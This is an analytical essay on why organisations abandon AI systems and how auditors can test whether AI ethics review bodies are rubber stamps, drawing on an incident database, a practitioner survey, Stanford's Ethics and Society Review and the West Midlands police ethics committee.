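### Why organisations drop AI systems

Without refusal counts, researchers can look for systems that organisations abandoned for any reason. Chappidi and Singh did this in two ways and got very different results.

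Chappidi and Singh first searched a public database of AI incidents and controversies, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. In 143 of them, the organisation's recorded response included a word such as "suspension" or "scrapped". They removed 52 that didn't involve an AI system or in which the organisation had kept the system or brought it back. In the remaining 91 cases, from 2016 to 2025, organisations had dropped 85% of the systems after deployment and only 5% at the proposal stage. Ethical concerns, most often about bias or privacy, contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions.

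They then surveyed practitioners recruited through professional networks, mailing lists and workshops. The 28 people whose answers they kept described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned, 5 that went ahead although the respondent thought they should have been abandoned, and 23 projects that the respondents considered justified.

| Reason for abandoning the system, or for thinking it should have been abandoned | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
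|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or resistance from users, staff, critics or others | 45 or 48 | 8 |
| Legal concerns | 37 or 38 | 1 |
| Problems in development, such as poor data or performance | 23 or 26 | 14 |
| Organisational reasons, such as changed priorities | 3 or 10 | 9 |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 | 9 |

Many cases had several reasons. The table gives two figures where the paper's summary table and its text disagree. The disagreement is large only for organisational reasons, and even there the survey's share is much higher.

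Much of the contrast comes from how the cases were selected. People add systems to an incident database when they have caused public harm or controversy, so those systems have usually been deployed and drawn ethical objections. Suppose organisations abandon 1,000 systems, 100 of them at least partly because of ethical concerns. If the database lists 60 of those 100 and 9 of the other 900, then 87% of its cases will involve ethical concerns, although the true share is 10%.

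The survey has different weaknesses. It is small, its participants volunteered, and they were more willing to describe projects that continued than projects that stopped. Engineers may also remember that the data was poor and forget that a colleague was uneasy about the purpose. Official explanations can leave out ethical reasons too. Stanford took down its language model Alpaca after critics worried about misinformation, but according to Chappidi and Singh, its spokesperson publicly mentioned only the cost of keeping the model running. The two samples therefore can't show what share of abandoned systems were dropped because of ethical objections, but they are good evidence that outsiders see a very different set of cases from the people who build the systems.

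In the survey, all three cases with ethical concerns were among the 12 that organisations abandoned, and each had other grounds for stopping. One was a chatbot for people applying for public assistance. The respondent who described it mentioned misinformation and overreliance, but also low use in a pilot and a schedule that was too long. Another system was meant to identify high-risk labour operations, but its developers couldn't measure what they wanted to predict. The third, a support tool for software engineers, had problems in all six categories. This fits the better-known cases at Google and OpenAI, where ethical objections succeeded when there were also other reasons to stop.

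None of the five projects that continued against the respondent's judgement involved a recorded ethical concern. One was a tool for extracting details from leases. The respondent had warned that it would make things up, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". Reviewers who considered only ethics might have approved all five projects. They would have had a better chance of stopping some of them if they had first checked whether the system worked.

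Most respondents reported no particular process for deciding whether to build a system. Many of these projects probably ended in a conversation or a budget meeting, so the company would have no refusal to count. The endings were not always final, since many respondents thought their organisation would probably return to the idea, for instance when it had more time or staff.

### Review bodies with better records

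Some review bodies outside companies have published more. The Black Country committee, a research ethics committee in England's health service, held eleven full meetings in 2013/14 and reviewed 42 projects. It gave an unfavourable opinion on three, or 7%, according to its annual report to the Health Research Authority. Most of the others received a favourable opinion, some with conditions. These figures cover one committee in one fairly distant year, but they show that even an established type of review may refuse only a few projects.

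Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review is closer to a company's legitimacy review, because it considers harm to society rather than to study participants. *ESR* (2021), by the review's founders, describes the process. Researchers who apply for certain grants write a statement about their project's risks and how they will address them. The funding programme chooses the proposals it wants to fund and passes them to a panel of academics from fields such as anthropology, medicine, philosophy and computer science. At least two panellists read each proposal and score their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying ones. The programme doesn't release the money until the process is complete, though it keeps the final decision.

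In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 projects and sent back 16 (39%), including all six large grants. Three of the smaller projects went back more than once. The panel eventually supported all 41.

The panel refused nothing, but that alone doesn't make it a rubber stamp. Its founders wanted to help researchers improve their projects, and they treat a recommendation against funding as a last resort. In one project on AI tutors, for example, the panel asked whether schools would use the system to replace teachers, and the researchers committed to designing it on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room.

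The difference between the two refusal records could also be luck. Together, the English committee and the Stanford panel refused three of the 83 projects they reviewed. If those refusals had been spread at random across the projects, all three would have come from the English committee about one time in eight.

A committee has advised the police in the West Midlands, in England, on their data projects since 2019. Under the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Terms of Reference as at 1 April 2019* (2019), it can advise the chief constable and the elected commissioner who oversees the force to approve a project, approve it with minor or major amendments, or reject it. It can also ask for more information, or advise on whether to continue work the police have already started.

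*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people about this committee, including members, police staff and community representatives. The clearest example of the committee's influence is a model for predicting who would commit an offence with a gun or knife in the next two years. Its developers reported a figure of 54%, and the committee repeatedly told them this wasn't good enough. Even that figure later turned out to be too high because of an error in the code. The police shelved the project, partly because of the committee's objections.

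One interviewee from the police side complained that finished tools sat unused while staff waited for the committee's permission, though the committee has no power to grant or refuse it. An advisory body can apparently have more influence than its charter gives it, at least when staff are reluctant to proceed without its support.

That influence is still hard to measure. Oswald and colleagues found that no public document systematically recorded whether the police had followed the committee's advice. One committee member hoped the work was making a real difference rather than just "tick-box compliance", but couldn't see whether it was. The later *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* gives examples of the panel's work but no totals. For instance, after members raised concerns about a chatbot for non-emergency calls, the police made it tell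 callers that they weren't talking to a real person. The panel also asked the developers of an algorithm for assessing stalking risk to come back after further work.

Refusals can be hard to count even from full minutes. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2020) records a project that the force's data scientists had dropped. The committee praised them for being willing to drop it, and the entry for its advice reads "No advice required as project discontinued". This was a good result, and it may have come about partly because the team knew it would have to face the committee. But it wouldn't appear as a refusal in a table of decisions.

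### Why a refusal rate alone proves little

A review can stop a bad idea before anyone submits it. Suppose two similar companies each have 1,000 ideas for AI systems, of which 50 are illegitimate, and neither company's review refuses a sound project. One company has a strong review, so its staff know that certain ideas will fail and drop 40 of the 50 themselves. The other has a weak review, and its staff submit all 1,000.

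| | Strong review | Weak review |
|---|---|---|
| Illegitimate ideas | 50 | 50 |
| Dropped before submission | 40 | 0 |
| Illegitimate ideas submitted | 10 | 50 |
| All ideas submitted | 960 | 1,000 |
| Refused | 8 | 8 |
| Refusal rate | 0.83% | 0.80% |
| Illegitimate ideas stopped | 48 | 8 |
| Illegitimate ideas approved | 2 | 42 |

The two reviews refuse projects at almost the same rate, but the weak one approves 21 times as many illegitimate systems. Its reviewers catch only 16% of the bad projects they see, compared with 80% for the strong review. Outsiders can't calculate those percentages from published decisions, because nobody has labelled the bad projects in advance.

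There is some evidence that review affects people before they submit anything. One engineer told the Stanford researchers that the team had spent two hours thinking up bad uses for its technology because the panel would read the proposal, adding, "We don't want to be embarrassed". That team improved its proposal rather than dropping it, but the same worry could lead another team to give up. The example also leaves out the good projects that deterrence could prevent. If the strong review also deterred teams from proposing a tenth of the 950 sound ideas, the company would lose 95 good projects to stop 48 bad ones.

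A high refusal rate can make a review look better than it is. Reviewers may be refusing sound projects, or teams may be wasting time on proposals that a clear list of barred uses would have ruled out. When a company publishes its first such list, its refusal rate may fall because the review has improved.

The number of refusals is more informative when a body has reviewed many cases and refused none. Suppose 1% of the projects that reach reviewers deserve refusal, and the reviewers recognise half of those. Over 1,900 cases, they should refuse nine or ten, and the chance that they would refuse none is less than one in 10,000. A body that has refused none should be able to explain why. Perhaps teams withdraw at the first objection, or the reviewers turn every objection into a condition of approval.

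Companies could make rubber-stamping easier to detect by publishing how many projects they approved unchanged, approved with conditions, sent back, refused and approved by override, along with how many projects teams withdrew after a reviewer objected. Withdrawals would be especially useful to count because they include many of the projects that a review stops without a formal refusal, though some teams withdraw for unrelated reasons.

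### Testing whether reviewers notice

An auditor with access to the company can go beyond these totals and test the review itself. Most of the tests below are based on reasoning, not on trials in companies, so a company should expect to adjust them.

The most direct way to detect a rubber stamp is to plant cases. The auditor writes proposals that ought to fail, for reasons agreed beforehand with the directors, and submits them through the normal route. Some should use harmless language to describe a system with an illegitimate purpose, such as a benefits system designed to make claims harder to pursue. Others should have a serious flaw in the evidence. The auditor should mix in the same number of sound proposals, because otherwise a committee could pass the test by refusing everything.

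Planting ten bad proposals over a year would be enough to expose a very weak committee. A committee with an even chance of catching each one would catch eight or more only about 5% of the time. The reviewers should know that the company plants cases, but not when. Testing them without warning might catch more mistakes, but it would damage their trust in the auditor.

The West Midlands committee faced something like a planted case by accident. One of the police's models forecasts which offenders will commit the most harmful crimes. An internal evaluation in 2022 put its accuracy at 92% but its precision at only 38%, meaning that 62% of the people it flagged as future high-harm offenders were wrongly flagged. Precision had also fallen since the first tests. Oswald and colleagues found no comment on the drop in the committee's minutes from that meeting or later ones, though the minutes aren't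 a full transcript and someone may have raised it. An auditor could put a similar pair of figures into a planted file and see whether anybody asks about the lower one.

A planted case is easily spoiled if someone leaks it, or if reviewers guess that it is fake because none of their colleagues has heard of the project. A fictional project also has no angry sponsor, so the committee may refuse it and then give way on the next real one. The auditor can reduce both problems by having a senior manager pose as the sponsor and argue for the project as hard as a real sponsor would.

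In a second review, the auditor removes the committee's decisions from a sample of past files and asks people outside the company what they would have decided. The sample should contain mostly difficult cases, since agreement on easy ones means little. Two committees that each approved 95% of projects at random would still agree about 90% of the time.

Reasonable people differ about legitimacy, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the company's reviewers were wrong. Having two outside panels read the same files helps. If the panels often agree with each other and seldom with the company, the company's reviewers probably have a problem. If the panels also disagree with each other, the cases may be hard.

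A company can game this test by choosing friendly outsiders or giving them files that omit awkward facts. The directors should therefore choose the panels, and the outsiders should be able to question the project team and read its original documents. Even the better-documented review bodies outside industry were evaluated by insiders. The founders of Stanford's review wrote the evaluation of its first year, and Marion Oswald, who chairs the West Midlands committee, led the study of it. Both teams took precautions, such as keeping interviewees anonymous, but a company should want an evaluator with less at stake.

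### Testing whether reviews change anything

A review that rarely refuses projects may still change them a great deal. The auditor can compare each project's first submission with the launched version and count the projects that changed. A change should count only if it affects what the system does to people, who may use it or what data it takes, so extra documentation shouldn't count.

Asking teams whether a review influenced them isn't enough to detect a rubber stamp. In the survey of Stanford's smaller grants, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design. But when the researchers interviewed 16 participants, only four could name a specific part of the research they had changed. Another six were at an early stage and expected the review to influence their work later, so the 58% may turn out to be accurate. Two of the four described significant changes, and one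 of them was thinking of rebuilding the whole project around privacy.

Microsoft's radiology tool shows what a material change can look like. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the team took steps that included leaving the feature off by default and blocking drafts from being filed in a patient's record until a radiologist approved them. An auditor would still need to see the first submission, because the team might have planned these safeguards anyway.

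Teams can game this measure by adding a feature they expect to lose. The retailer in the earlier example might propose to scan applicants' social media accounts as well as predict who will quit, then drop the scanning as a concession. The reviewers could then record a major change even though they approved the part they should have refused. The auditor can detect this by checking plans and emails from before the submission for evidence that anybody intended to build the feature.

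The auditor should check conditions separately, by drawing a random sample of past ones and examining the running products rather than taking the team's word. A sample of 30 is large enough to be useful, because if a tenth of all conditions were broken, the auditor would have only a 4% chance of finding none of them. The auditor should then ask what the company did about each broken condition, since a review body that ignores one has in effect approved the project without it.

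Reviewers can make compliance look good by setting conditions that are easy to meet. Researchers on another Stanford project wanted to measure stress at work and recognised that oppressive employers might use the technology for surveillance. After two rounds of discussion, the panel accepted their promise to explain in every paper from the project why the privacy protections matter. *ESR* presents this as appropriate to the level of risk, and for early research it may have been. Anyone can check whether the papers include the explanation, but the explanation wouldn't stop an employer from building the same system without the protections. An auditor should therefore also ask what harm each condition could prevent.

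### Overrides and time

A register of overrides can show whether management respects the review, but only when read alongside the number of refusals, because a company with no refusals will have no overrides either. An occasional override with a serious written reason is probably a healthy sign, because it suggests that reviewers will refuse projects that executives want.

Managers can keep the register empty by pressuring reviewers before they decide. Google's launch of Bard wouldn't have appeared in a count of overrides, because the head of the review team reportedly removed a recommendation against release. This is another reason to collect members' written votes before the discussion. The auditor can compare those votes with the final decisions and look for cases where several members changed their minds after a senior manager spoke. A good argument may have persuaded them, in which case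 the record should include it.

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, but also the weakest. A committee that decides seven cases in a two-hour meeting spends about 17 minutes on each. That may be enough for a minor update if everyone has read the file, but it's probably too short for a new system that will decide who gets medical care. The auditor should count the hours reviewers spend reading and asking questions, but not the weeks a file spends in a queue. The auditor can also check whether difficult cases get more time than easy ones, since reviewers who spend 17 minutes on every case probably aren't distinguishing between them.

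Reviewers who know that someone is timing them can prolong meetings, so the auditor should look at the questions the team had to answer, the documents the reviewers requested, and the outside experts they consulted. Reviewers can fake these too, but doing so takes more effort, and inventing a question about a project requires reading at least some of the file.

Several tests together are harder to game than one. Holding long meetings to look thorough won't help a committee catch a planted case, and an outsider who reads the original plans may notice that a team added a feature only to give it up in review. A company that can run only two tests should probably plant cases and check conditions, because both rely on what the auditor observes rather than on what reviewers or project teams report about themselves. Whoever runs the tests should report to the directors, because the audit can itself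 become a rubber stamp if the results go first to the head of the review body or to the executive whose products it reviews.
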